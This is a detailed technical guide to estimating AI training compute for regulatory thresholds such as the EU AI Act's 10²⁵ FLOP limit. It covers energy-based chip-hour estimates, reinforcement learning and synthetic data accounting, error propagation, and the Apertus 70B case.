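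California's SB 53, which is now in force, and New York's RAISE Act both define a frontier model without a cost test, and the EU's thresholds don't include one either. SB 53 does, however, place its heavier duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The SB 1047 test would have been awkward to apply at current prices. A training run of 10²⁶ operations in 8-bit arithmetic, at 40% of the H100's peak, takes about 35 million chip-hours. That costs $96 million at the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 per chip-hour, and $124 million at the median advertised price of $3.53. SB 1047's $100 million threshold falls between the two, so whether it would have covered a run just above 10²⁶ operations depends on which price counts as the average market price.

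Casper and colleagues want both a compute threshold and a cost threshold, with either one enough to trigger the rules. Data written by people is expensive but takes no compute, while data written by a model is cheap but takes a lot, so a developer could choose its mix to stay below a single threshold. They add that the cost of services from another company is easy to audit even if the compute behind them is unknown. That is true of the amount paid, but if the developer had a large discount or owned its chips, an audit wouldn't settle the market value, which SB 1047 used for its cost threshold.

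### From metered energy to chip-hours

An electricity bill gives energy in kilowatt-hours, so the provider doesn't need a price. The calculation is

chip-hours = metered energy ÷ (facility overhead × average power per chip)

The facility overhead, or power usage effectiveness (PUE), is the data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity used by its computing equipment. Most of the remaining electricity goes to cooling and to losses in power distribution. Cottier and colleagues use a PUE of 1.1 for the largest technology companies' data centres and 1.25 for others.

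Suppose the provider with the $12 million bill had owned its chips, and the meter showed 5 GWh (5 million kWh) for the training period. With an overhead of 1.25, the computing equipment would have used 4 million kWh. At 1 kW per chip, that is 4 million chip-hours, which matches the estimate from the bill. This agreement would support the chip-hour estimate but not the compute estimate, because both methods would use the same utilisation figure to convert chip-hours into compute.

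What a meter measures depends on where it is installed. A utility meter covers the whole site, including cooling, office space and any other clusters. A meter on the racks leaves out the cooling, so the provider must not divide its reading by the overhead. If the site also runs models for users, the provider must subtract the energy that uses, as with a shared bill. BLOOM's developers had tracked energy by project, so they could attribute 37% of the total to the final run of the largest model.

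### Measured power of H100 machines

The power per chip has to include a share of the power used by the rest of the machine, such as processors, memory and fans. The manufacturer's rated power is easy to find, but it is a maximum. Nvidia rates its machine with eight H100s at 10.2 kW. Newkirk and colleagues measured how much power such machines use during training.

One dataset combines measurements from one machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory with published benchmark data from a cloud company that used up to 64 machines. It contains 116,646 power readings from nine training runs of language and image models. No run averaged more than 7.8 kW per machine, or 76% of the rated power. This is close to the 75% that Cottier and colleagues had assumed for GPUs. They use 43% for Google's TPU chips, so a provider can't apply the GPU figure to other hardware.

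The table applies several of the H100 figures to the invented 5 GWh bill.

| Situation | Power per machine | Power per chip | Chip-hours from 5 GWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted average for a large language model | 7.3 kW | 0.91 kW | 4.4 million |
| Highest average in a measured run | 7.8 kW | 0.97 kW | 4.1 million |
| Stress test | 8.4 kW | 1.05 kW | 3.8 million |
| Rated maximum | 10.2 kW | 1.28 kW | 3.1 million |

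The 1 kW in the example is slightly above the measured averages, which allows for some storage and network equipment outside the machines. Using the rated maximum instead would lower the chip-hour estimate by more than a fifth.

The lowest average power draw for a language model was 5.9 kW, but that benchmark lasted about two minutes, and startup probably took much of that time. The longer runs of one and eight hours are a better guide, and they averaged 7.7 and 7.8 kW.

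From these data, Newkirk and colleagues built a model that predicts a machine's power from the number of operations in a training step and the type of network. The predicted power rises from the idle level towards a ceiling as the work per machine increases. The model's energy predictions were off by an average of about 11% for the runs they used to build the model and 5.4% for four others. Multiplying the training time by rated power gave larger errors, averaging 37% with the machine's rating and 27% with the ratings of the chips alone (a chart in the paper gives 42% and 22%).

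An error of 5–11% would be good enough for most purposes, but it may not hold for a large model, which takes tens of thousands of chips months to train, with crashes and restarts that lower the average power. A provider that still has the machines can measure the power one of them draws while training a similar model. It should average over at least several hours, because power draw during language-model training drops whenever the chips wait for each other.

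Newkirk and colleagues also give an example that can test the conversion, in which 20,000 H100s train for 90 days, or 43.2 million chip-hours, and use an estimated 49 GWh. They assume an overhead of 1.1 and another 10% for losses in power conversion. Dividing the energy by both factors and by 0.91 kW gives 44.4 million chip-hours, which is 3% too many. Leaving out the separate factor for conversion losses gives 48.8 million, which is 13% too many. However, the usual definition of overhead, which Newkirk and colleagues also give, already includes losses in power distribution. A provider should check which losses its own overhead figure covers before adding a separate allowance for them.

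Idle chips also use energy. An H100 machine draws 1.8 kW when idle, about a quarter of its power during training. The provider can subtract this energy if it knows from purchase records and maintenance reports how long the cluster was idle. Detailed power readings would show the idle periods directly, but Newkirk and colleagues note that these readings are usually no longer available months or years after training.

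### Why power cannot replace utilisation

Converting energy straight into operations, without estimating chip-hours, is reliable only if energy use closely follows the number of operations. Westenberg suggests that on a given chip, the number of operations is a good approximation of energy use, but measurements that Enskat and Wiesner published in August 2026 show that this holds only under restricted conditions.

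Power was also recorded in the runs that compared MFU with displayed GPU utilisation. A straight line fitted for each type of chip predicted power from MFU with an average error of between 3.5% and 13.7%, depending on the chip. Fitting a separate line for each number format and batch size reduced the error to about 1%, but this was measured on the same runs used for the fit, so the error is likely to be higher for new runs.

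These errors apply to predicting power from MFU, but a provider with an electricity bill needs to estimate MFU from power. On the A100, power rises by about 4.5 watts for each percentage point of MFU. The average error of 11% is 34 watts at the chip's typical power with large batches, or 7.5 points of MFU. A run with an actual MFU of 28% could easily look like one with 20% or 36%.

Small batches make the problem much worse, because the chips are moving data most of the time. An A100 drew 189 watts processing one text at a time and 307 watts processing 128. It did 70 times as much useful arithmetic with the larger batch, but drew only 62% more power. The difference was only 7 watts on Nvidia's smaller L4, which draws most of its power even when idle.

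The separate lines for each format and batch size are accurate enough to be useful, and a provider could measure them on its own chips. But it would need to know the original run's format and batch size, which are usually in the settings files that disappeared with the logs. The tests also used single chips, so they don't include the power that large clusters use for communication, and none of the chips were H100s. Enskat and Wiesner expect their method to fail for text generation, where a model produces one token at a time and does little arithmetic relative to the data it moves. A kilowatt-hour used to generate rollouts can therefore represent far fewer operations than one used for pre-training.

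## Counting reinforcement learning and synthetic data

The standard formula fails more clearly for reinforcement learning than for any other stage of training. The 6 operations per parameter per token in 6ND cover the model's updates, but not generating the rollouts or running the models that score them. Developers also often train on only part of the generated text, so the number of training tokens can be smaller than the number generated. Estimates for synthetic data need a similar correction to include the compute used to generate it.

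### Operations per token

The solution is to count each kind of pass separately:

| Work | Operations per token |
|---|---|
| Reading a prompt or generating text | 2 × the model's active parameters |
| Scoring with a reward model | 2 × the reward model's active parameters |
| Comparing with a reference model | 2 × the reference model's active parameters |
| Updating the model | 6 × the model's active parameters |

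The reference model is a frozen earlier copy, and the developer penalises the new model for moving too far away from it.

Take an invented model with 37 billion active parameters, the same number as DeepSeek-V3. It generates 1 trillion tokens, and the developer trains it on half of them:

- generation: 2 × 37 billion × 1 trillion = 7.4 × 10²² FLOP
- updates: 6 × 37 billion × 0.5 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP

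The total is about 1.85 × 10²³ FLOP. The standard formula underestimates this by 40% if D is the number of tokens used in the updates, and overestimates it by 20% if D is the number generated. If a reward model and a reference model of the same size also process the full trillion tokens, each adds 7.4 × 10²² FLOP, bringing the total to 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, three times the compute for the updates.

Which rows apply depends on the method. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, describes how the company trained R1-Zero with simple rules that check whether a maths answer is right or a program passes its tests. This training used a reference model but no reward model. DeepSeek used every answer for one update, so the count is 2 + 2 + 6 = 10 operations per active parameter per token. For the later model R1, DeepSeek added reward models in the last 400 steps. They have the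 same architecture as R1, so each token they process takes about as many operations as a token R1 generates.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used neither a reward model nor a reference model, but they discarded some of the text their model generated. The model answers each question 16 times. If the answers are all right or all wrong, there is nothing to learn from comparing them, so the final recipe leaves them out of the update. When they tested two other developers' recipes, they generated 1,280 answers per step and had more than 768 left after this filter, which means it removed less than 40%.

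The number of generated tokens should come from the logs of the machines that generated them, with three corrections:

- Evaluations may be in the same logs. Khatri and colleagues tested their model every 100 steps with 16,000 answers, compared with 76,800 answers for training in the same period. If the logs don't separate the two, the count is about a fifth too high.
- Some software guesses several tokens ahead and has the model check them all in one pass. DeepSeek did this to speed up generation. A rejected guess uses compute but leaves no token in the output.
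- A model that works in many turns, for example by running code and reading the result, also reads tokens it didn't write. If each of 50 turns adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads or writes 50,000 tokens. If the software doesn't store its earlier calculations and starts again at every turn, the model processes almost 1.3 million.

### What the Commission's text settles

The annex to the European Commission's guidelines does not mention rollouts, so some of the rules for reinforcement learning are inferred rather than explicit. The table applies to the cumulative compute counted toward the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

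| Compute | Does it count? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Updates to the model | Yes, explicit | Anything that directly contributes to parameter updates |
| Generating non-public synthetic data, including rejects | Yes, explicit | The annex covers this case |
| Training reward models and value functions | No, explicit | On the list of exclusions |
| Evaluations | No, explicit | On the list of exclusions |
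| Generating rollouts | Yes, inferred | They contribute to capabilities and resemble non-public synthetic data |
| Rollouts dropped before the update | Yes, inferred | They resemble rejected synthetic data |
| Running reward and reference models | Yes, inferred | They contribute to capabilities, and the exclusion covers only training |
| Generating the data that trains a reward model | No, inferred | It is part of training the reward model |
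| Reading the same context again at every turn | No, inferred | It resembles recomputation to save memory |

The case for counting rollouts is strong, because a rollout is unpublished text that a model wrote and a developer trained on, which is close to a definition of non-public synthetic data. It is weaker for reward models, because the Commission might have meant to exclude everything related to auxiliary models. A provider near the threshold should include the compute reward models use for scoring and record it separately. For the lower threshold of 10²³, it is unclear whether even rollouts count.

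The Commission's exclusion of value functions matters for PPO, an older method of reinforcement learning that trains a second network, the value model, to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out. This network is usually about as large as the model itself, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025). Training it takes another 6 operations per parameter per token, which the Commission excludes, so a provider that used PPO has chip-hours in its records that don't count. DeepSeek's method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same question and needs no value model.

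### Why generation leaves chips idle

A model generates text one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's weights from memory. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second. In the time it takes to read one 16-bit weight, it could do almost 600 operations, but generating a token for a single text takes only 2 operations per weight, so the chip would have to generate about 300 texts at once to keep its arithmetic units busy. In training, all the tokens of a text are already known, so the chip can process thousands of them each time it reads a weight.

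Running more texts at once helps only up to a point. For each text, the chip also has to read the stored calculations for all the earlier tokens, and different texts share only those for the prompt. The stored calculations take up memory, which limits how many texts can run at once. In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert processes only some of the tokens, so using the chip well requires even more texts. Near the end of a batch, many chips sit idle until the longest answers are finished. DeepSeek allowed R1-Zero up to 65,536 tokens per answer in the last part of training.

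Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 80 Nvidia GB200 chips, using 64 for generation and 16 for updates. If every generated token went into an update, the generation chips together did 2 operations per parameter for each token and the update chips did 6, so each update chip did 12 times as much useful arithmetic as each generation chip. If the filter removed 40% of the answers, the ratio was still about 7.

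Both groups of chips together also ran far below their peak. Most runs took about 1,500 chip-hours for the first 1,000 steps, with 768 answers per step. Even if every question and its answer had together filled the 16,384-token limit, the runs would have processed 12.6 billion tokens in those steps, using 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP each. This is about 6% of what the chips could have done at a 16-bit peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s, or perhaps 8% if attention is counted. Beam's pre-training reached 21% in steady operation.

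Utilisation also depends on how the developer organises the work. In one arrangement that Khatri and colleagues tested, the generating chips finish a large batch of answers before the training chips process it. In another, the generating chips produce answers continuously and receive new weights as soon as the weights are ready. The second arrangement leaves chips idle less often, so the same number of tokens takes fewer chip-hours. A provider therefore can't take its utilisation figure from another company's report unless both used a similar set-up.

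### Splitting the chip-hours

If a provider multiplies all its reinforcement learning hours by the utilisation it measured in pre-training, it overestimates the compute. Suppose the invented model ran on H100s and reached 35% utilisation during updates but only 5% during generation, both relative to the 16-bit peak:

| Part | Chip-hours | Utilisation | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 416,000 | 5% | 7.4 × 10²² FLOP |
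| Updates | 89,000 | 35% | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Total, counted separately | 505,000 | 10% on average | 1.85 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Total, with 35% for all hours | 505,000 | 35% | 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP |

The last row is 3.4 times too high.

If separate groups of chips generate and update, as in Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the provider can get the split from the group sizes recorded in the scheduler or the settings file. Their largest run took 100,000 chip-hours, so if it used the same 64-to-16 split, 80,000 went to generation. If the same chips do both in turn, the provider needs timestamps. DeepSeek's software loads the model for generation, then the reference and reward models for scoring, then the model again for the update. It clears the chips' memory after each phase, so the times of these switches show how long each phase lasted. The rule-based checks run alongside the other phases and don't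 need the chips' memory, so no chip-hours need to be assigned to them.

Utilisation is fairly easy to measure for the updates, because they resemble ordinary training. It is harder to measure for generation, and errors have a large effect. If the provider in the example assumed a generation utilisation of 10% instead of 5%, its total would be 40% too high. It is safer to calculate only the compute for updates from chip-hours and derive the compute for generation from the ratio of tokens, which doesn't require a generation utilisation. The invented model generated 2 tokens for each one it trained on, so generation took 2 × 2 = 4 operations per parameter for every 6 in the updates, or two thirds as much compute. Two thirds of 1.1 × 10²³ is 7.4 × 10²² operations.

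Sometimes only the total hours are left. The provider can then estimate the average utilisation as

U = (2g + 6) ÷ (2g ÷ U₁ + 6 ÷ U₂)

where g is the number of tokens generated for each token trained on, U₁ the utilisation during generation and U₂ the utilisation during updates. With g = 2, 5% and 35%, this gives 10.3%. Scoring needs its own term, but its utilisation is usually closer to that of the updates, since the text already exists and the chip can process many tokens together.

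### What developers have disclosed

According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek used 512 H800 chips to train R1-Zero for about 198 hours and R1 for about 80 hours, and another 5,000 chip-hours to generate data for supervised fine-tuning.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Compared with DeepSeek-V3's pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | 3.8% |
| Generating fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
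| Training R1 | 41,000 | 1.5% |
| Total | 147,000 | 5.5% |

These figures fit the $294,000 total cost reported in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. At $2 per chip-hour, the price Epoch AI uses in *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, that pays for 147,000 chip-hours.

Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of its pre-training compute, measured in chip-hours. Its share of operations was probably much smaller. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or 5.3 million in total. If the answers averaged 8,000 tokens (an illustrative figure), then at 10 operations per parameter per token, the reinforcement learning took 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, about 0.5% of the pre-training total. That would mean the chips averaged a little over 4% of their 16-bit peak. Assuming instead the 35% utilization that DeepSeek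 reached in pre-training, the same chip-hours would give 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times as much.

If every answer had been as long as DeepSeek allowed, R1-Zero would have generated 211 billion tokens. That upper limit corresponds to 7.8 × 10²² FLOP, or 2.4% of the pre-training compute. Attention could more than double the FLOP figure at such lengths, but the real answers were much shorter on average.

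This makes it very hard to defend Epoch AI's estimate that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took a fifth as much compute as the pre-training. A fifth would be about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP. To reach that in 101,000 chip-hours, the chips would have had to run at about 90% of their 8-bit peak while spending most of their time generating text. The lower compute figure also weakens the earlier example of the distillation loophole, in which R1 was one of V3's teachers. Counting the training of both R1 models would add at most a few percent to V3's total, rather than the 20% suggested by the older estimate.

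For closed models, only outside estimates and ratios are available. Epoch AI thinks that the reasoning training of OpenAI's o1 probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, which it assumes was the base model. Khatri and colleagues cite OpenAI for a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from o1 to o3, and xAI for a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. If reinforcement learning starts at a tenth of pre-training compute and grows tenfold while pre-training stays the same, it makes up half of the total. Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning compute was growing tenfold every three to five months. That pace can't last long, because reinforcement learning would soon need more chips than any developer has. But growth this fast makes DeepSeek's low share from early 2025 a poor default for a model trained in 2026.

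Khatri and colleagues' project used more than 400,000 chip-hours in total. The largest run used 100,000, and most of the rest went into comparing methods. If the model from the largest run had been released commercially, the Commission's exclusion for exploratory research would probably have kept those comparisons out of the model's compute total.

### Synthetic data from the provider's own models

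Synthetic data is counted the same way as rollouts, at 2 operations per active parameter of the generating model for each token it reads or writes. The token count should again come from the generation logs, because discarded samples also used compute. Erben and colleagues point out that a developer might keep the best of 10 answers or the best of 100. The model could therefore have generated 10 billion tokens or 100 billion to produce a finished file of 1 billion. If the logs are gone, the provider needs to know at least what share of samples passed the filter.

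Some generated text never appears in a training file. Epoch AI gives the example of Kimi K2, a Chinese model whose developers used other models to create practice environments with tools, tasks and marking criteria. The compute used to create these environments contributed to Kimi K2's capabilities, so it belongs in the total under the Commission's general rule, although the annex doesn't mention this case.

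The share of compute used to generate synthetic data varies greatly. DeepSeek used 5,000 chip-hours to create R1's fine-tuning data, or about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP at 5% utilisation, which is negligible next to V3's pre-training. For Microsoft's phi-4, the share was about a quarter.

### Tokens bought from another company

Phi-4's synthetic data came from another company's closed model. In such cases, the provider training the new model doesn't know how many parameters the closed model has or how many chip-hours it used, but does have a bill that lists the tokens. The Commission's rule makes no exception for bought data, so the provider has to estimate the compute used to generate it.

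Suppose a provider bought 150 billion input tokens and 50 billion output tokens. Published models suggest a range for the active parameters. Beam has 23 billion and Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion, so 20 to 400 billion is reasonable for a large closed model:

- low: 2 × 20 billion × 200 billion = 8 × 10²¹ FLOP
- high: 2 × 400 billion × 200 billion = 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP

The geometric mean is 3.6 × 10²² FLOP, and the true value could be up to 4.5 times higher or lower. Even this range isn't certain, because a small closed model could be well below it (gpt-oss-120b has only 5 billion active parameters) and the largest could be above it.

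The price can provide a second upper limit, along the lines Casper and colleagues suggested. If the provider paid $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the bill was $800,000. At the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 per chip-hour, that would buy 292,000 H100-hours. At 10% utilisation, those hours produce 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP, somewhat below the upper end of the range. This assumes that the seller covered the cost of its chips. At 20% utilisation, the limit would rise to 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which is too high to narrow the range.

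The token count should come from the bill rather than the saved text, because the bill includes discarded answers and, for reasoning models, usually the reasoning that the customer never sees. The provider can leave out discounted "cached" input if an earlier line of the bill covers its first use, because the seller has already processed those tokens and stored the result.

A range this wide is often good enough for purchased tokens, though it would be useless for a whole model. The high estimate in the example is only 1.6% of the EU's systemic-risk threshold, so the provider can add that estimate to its total. To reach a tenth of the threshold, the provider would have to buy 1.25 trillion tokens from a model with 400 billion active parameters, for about $5 million at the same average price. A provider that buys on that scale can ask the seller for an upper limit on the operations per token,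 which reveals less than the model's exact size would.

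## Combining the estimates and stating the error

A 10% error in the pre-training estimate usually affects a provider's total far more than a fourfold error in the number of tokens it bought. The provider therefore needs to add up the stages in FLOP and record each stage's error in FLOP.

The table combines the estimates for an invented model across the stages that count towards the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Each error is a range that the provider expects to contain the true value 19 times out of 20.

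| Stage | Method | Compute | Error | Error in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Training logs | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | 5% | 3.6 × 10²³ |
| Training on long texts | Training logs | 4 × 10²³ | 10% | 4 × 10²² |
| Unpublished synthetic data | Generation logs | 5 × 10²³ | 30% | 1.5 × 10²³ |
| Reinforcement learning | Updates plus token ratio | 9 × 10²³ | 40% | 3.6 × 10²³ |
| Total | | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | 6% | 5.3 × 10²³ |

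Reinforcement learning accounts for a tenth of the compute but contributes as much uncertainty as pre-training. A better count of the long-text stage would make no visible difference to the combined estimate.

### How errors combine

The four errors add up to 9.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or 10% of the total. The table gives only 6% because the errors are independent, and all four estimates are unlikely to be too low at once. To combine independent errors, the provider squares them, adds the squares and takes the root:

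√(3.6² + 0.4² + 1.5² + 3.6²) × 10²³ ≈ 5.3 × 10²³ FLOP

When an estimate multiplies its inputs, the same rule applies to the percentage errors. For a hardware estimate with errors of 1% in the number of chips, 3% in the hours and 10% in the utilisation, the result is

√(1² + 3² + 10²) ≈ 10.5%

Almost all of this error comes from the utilisation. Cleaning up the scheduler records until the hours are accurate to 1% would only reduce the total error to 10.1%.

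The rule doesn't work for errors with a common cause. Suppose a provider measures utilisation separately in each of 12 months, with an independent error of 10% each time. The error of the average is about 3%. If the provider instead assumes one figure for the whole year and that figure is 10% too high, every month's estimate is 10% too high, and so is the total. A profiler that misses the same kernel in every stage causes the same kind of error. Errors like these should be added directly.

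The error range shouldn't cover mistakes such as using the wrong peak speed or mistaking busy time for MFU. Either one can make the estimate two or more times too high, and a range wide enough to allow for both would be useless. The provider has to find such mistakes instead, and the best way is to make a second estimate from different records.

### Comparing two estimates

The estimates should be compared one stage at a time, because chip records often include work that the operation count leaves out. Suppose the invented model's pre-training took 5.5 million H100-hours, and counters on the chips' matrix units showed 40% utilisation with no recomputation. That gives 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 9% more than the estimate from the logs. With errors of 5% for the logs and 10% for the hardware estimate, a gap of up to about 11% is not surprising.

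If the gap is larger, its size is often a clue:

| Larger estimate ÷ smaller estimate | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| 1.33 | The hardware estimate includes full recomputation |
| 2 | Wrong number format, sparse peak speed, or multiply-add pairs counted as one operation |
| 2 to 3 | Busy time used as utilisation |
| 3 | The operation count covers only the forward pass |
| 8 | Machine-hours mistaken for chip-hours |
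| Total ÷ active parameters | The operation count uses all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model |

There is little published evidence on how well the two methods agree. Erben and colleagues compared hardware estimates with operation counts for 23 models in Epoch AI's database. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, and a regression between them had an R² of 0.897. In an earlier check on a few models, Epoch AI had found that the estimates differed by at most a factor of 1.7, which it summarised as "within a factor of 2".

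Erben and colleagues repeat that factor of 2 as the maximum, but their figures don't fit it. If every ratio of the larger to the smaller estimate were between 1 and 2, with an average of 1.4, the standard deviation could be at most about 0.5. So at least one of the 23 models probably exceeds a factor of 2. The high R² doesn't rule out sizable errors either. If the regression used logarithms and the models' compute had a standard deviation of a factor of ten, an R² of 0.897 would still leave a typical scatter of about a factor of 2.

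What the comparison can show about error also depends on where the inputs came from. Erben and colleagues say the developers of these models had disclosed the necessary details, but the study doesn't list the source of each utilisation figure. Epoch AI often has to take such figures from comparable models, and it had utilisation estimates for only 22 models in a separate analysis of what drives the growth in compute. If a utilisation figure was an assumption, the comparison mostly tests that assumption. If it was an MFU the developer had calculated from the token count, the two estimates were bound to agree. In either case, the comparison doesn't show how far the estimates are from the truth.

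### Ranking the methods

The errors in this table are rough judgements based on cases where a better figure was available. They apply only if the provider has made none of the mistakes above.

| Method | Typical error | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens from logs × measured operations per token | Under 5% | Logs, settings files, checkpoints, one profiled step |
| Standard formula for a dense model and short texts | 5–10% | Parameters, tokens processed |
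| Chip-hours × utilisation measured on the chips | About 10% | Scheduler records, counter readings, number format |
| Chip-hours × assumed utilisation | 25% at best, a factor of 3 for Beam | Scheduler records, chip type, number format |
| Metered energy, assumed utilisation | 30% at best | Meter readings, facility overhead, power per chip |
| Cloud bill with unknown price, assumed utilisation | 40% at best | Accounts, chip type, dates |
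| Tokens bought from a closed model | A factor of 4 to 5 | Bill listing the tokens |

A provider doesn't always need the most accurate method. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that companies start with a hardware estimate to narrow down which models need a more precise count. An upper limit that assumes 100% utilisation can be enough for this first step.

### The 30% margin

The European Commission's 30% margin applies to the whole estimate, so a single stage can have a larger error, such as the invented model's 40% for reinforcement learning. Even if the provider had lost its logs and could estimate pre-training only to within 25%, the error in the total would be about 20%.

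The margin is a share of the reported figure, not the true one, so it allows larger overestimates than underestimates. A provider that reports 10²⁵ FLOP is within the margin if the true figure is anywhere from 7 × 10²⁴ to 1.3 × 10²⁵. An estimate can therefore be up to 43% above the true value but only 23% below it.

The two estimates in each of the 23 pairs differ, on average, by about as much as this margin. If the higher estimate is 1.4 times the lower one and the provider reports the lower one, the true value could be 40% above the reported figure, which is outside the margin. If the provider reports the higher one, the true value could be 29% below it, which is just inside the margin.

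### Should a provider average its estimates?

Erben and colleagues propose that providers report both a hardware estimate and an operation count, and that the mean of the two be used to decide whether the model crosses a threshold. The main text uses the geometric mean (the square root of the two estimates' product), but the guidance in the annex uses the harmonic mean (twice the product divided by the sum).

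The choice can decide the outcome. For estimates of 8 × 10²⁴ and 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the results are:

- harmonic mean: 9.9 × 10²⁴
- geometric mean: 1.02 × 10²⁵
- ordinary average: 1.05 × 10²⁵

Only the harmonic mean is below the EU threshold. It is always the lowest of the three means when the estimates differ, and it is always less than twice the smaller estimate. Suppose a model took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the provider's hardware estimate is correct, but its operation count misses most of the computation and gives 4 × 10²⁴. The harmonic mean is 6.7 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold. This is a flaw in a rule meant to catch under-reporting, and the only reason the annex gives for using the harmonic mean is that it makes the measurement more robust. The geometric mean is easier to justify because it treats an estimate of twice the true value and one of half the true value as equally large errors.

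If a provider has to average two estimates and expects the true value to lie between them, the ordinary average fits the Commission's margin best. Any value between the estimates is within 30% of that average as long as the larger estimate is at most 1.86 times the smaller. The limit is 1.69 for the geometric mean and 1.6 for the harmonic mean.

Averaging is usually the wrong response when estimates disagree. If one estimate contains a mistake, the average contains part of it. A more precise estimate should also get more weight. The weights are usually proportional to one divided by the square of the error, so for the invented model's pre-training the logs would count for 80% and the hardware estimate for 20%. This raises the average from 7.2 × 10²⁴ to 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a change too small to justify explaining the weighting to a regulator. The Commission doesn't ask for a mean, weighted or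 not. A provider should report its best estimate and keep the other as a check.

### A real case with several records

Apertus 70B is an open language model from EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Its technical report, *Apertus* (2025), gives 15 trillion training tokens, around 6 million chip-hours, 5 GWh of energy and a total of 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training.

The standard formula gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 6.5% less than the published total. The gap is similar to the one for Llama 3.1 405B, and attention probably explains most of it here too.

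The chips were Nvidia GH200 modules, whose GPU has about the same 16-bit peak speed as an H100. At that speed, six million GPU-hours give at most 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the published total implies a utilisation of about 32%, or 29% if the total is calculated with the standard formula. This is plausible, but the check is weak because any total between 6.4 × 10²⁴ and 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have given a utilisation in the usual range of 30–50%.

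The 6 million hours are also an undercount because they leave out time lost to loading weights, failures, downtime and early performance problems. The developers estimate that a run in a stable environment would take 90 days on 4,096 chips including overheads, which is 8.8 million chip-hours. Average utilisation over those hours would be only 21%.

The developers calculated the energy figure from those 90 days and an assumed 560 watts per module, so it isn't an independent record. Dividing 5 GWh by 560 watts returns the same 8.8 million chip-hours, apart from rounding. Someone who mistook the 5 GWh for a meter reading might conclude that it confirmed the 90-day estimate, or that the 6 million hours were wrong.

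The table shows what each record would give someone who didn't know the token count and assumed 40% utilisation:

| Record | Chip-hours | Compute at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Reported use of the main run | 6 million | 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 90 days on 4,096 chips | 8.8 million | 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 5 GWh at 560 watts | 8.9 million | 1.27 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Computing time granted | Over 10 million | Over 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

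The last row comes from EPFL's *Apertus*, which mentions a grant for this model and for research into other, specialised models. Three of the four estimates are above the systemic-risk threshold, and the first would be too at the 50% utilisation the Commission assumes in its examples. The operation count is clearly the better estimate here, because the developers know the architecture and the number of tokens, and their total agrees with a simple formula that suits a dense model. The figure to report for pre-training is 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding the full 30% brings it to 8.8 × 10²⁴, which is still below the threshold.

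### Estimates near a threshold

If a model's true compute is exactly 10²⁵ FLOP, the Commission's margin allows any estimate from 7.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.43 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Two careful providers could therefore train identical models, and only one would have to notify the Commission.

The successor to Apertus may fall in this range. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes further pre-training of the 70-billion-parameter model that took 1.50 million chip-hours. At the same 32% utilisation, that is about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the new version started from the old weights, as the description suggests, the Commission's rules require adding the original 6.74 × 10²⁴, for a total of 8.4 × 10²⁴. The logged hours leave out post-training and some other phases. Another 1.4 million chip-hours at the same utilisation would bring the total to the 10²⁵ threshold. The project was allocated 9 million chip-hours, and the logs cover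 roughly 2 million. Much of the difference may have gone into experiments, evaluations, smaller models and idle time, which don't count towards the total. Determining whether the model reached the threshold would require the missing records.

The same problem affects estimates between 7.7 × 10²² and 1.43 × 10²³ FLOP at the lower threshold of 10²³. Of the eight models in the Commission's annex, two are inside this range, at 10²³ and 1.3 × 10²³, and one is just below it, at 7.5 × 10²².

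Within the range, better records are worth the effort. The invented model's estimate is 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Assuming normally distributed errors, the chance that its true compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP is well below one in a thousand with an error of 6%. Losing the pre-training logs would raise the error to 20% and the chance to about one in seven. Both errors are within the Commission's margin, but a provider could comfortably rely on the estimate only with the smaller one.

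The 30% margin sets how accurate the estimate must be and doesn't raise the threshold, so a provider whose best estimate is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP can't subtract 30% to avoid notifying. The guidelines are less clear about a provider whose best estimate is 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP but whose range extends above the threshold. They base notification on "the estimated value" and otherwise ask for close monitoring. Under that wording, the provider doesn't have to notify yet, but it should try to narrow the range and record why it thinks the model is below the threshold.

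### Notifying before training ends

Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once a model meets the threshold or the provider knows that it will. Companies plan large training runs and reserve chips in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the cumulative compute before the main pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks begin then.

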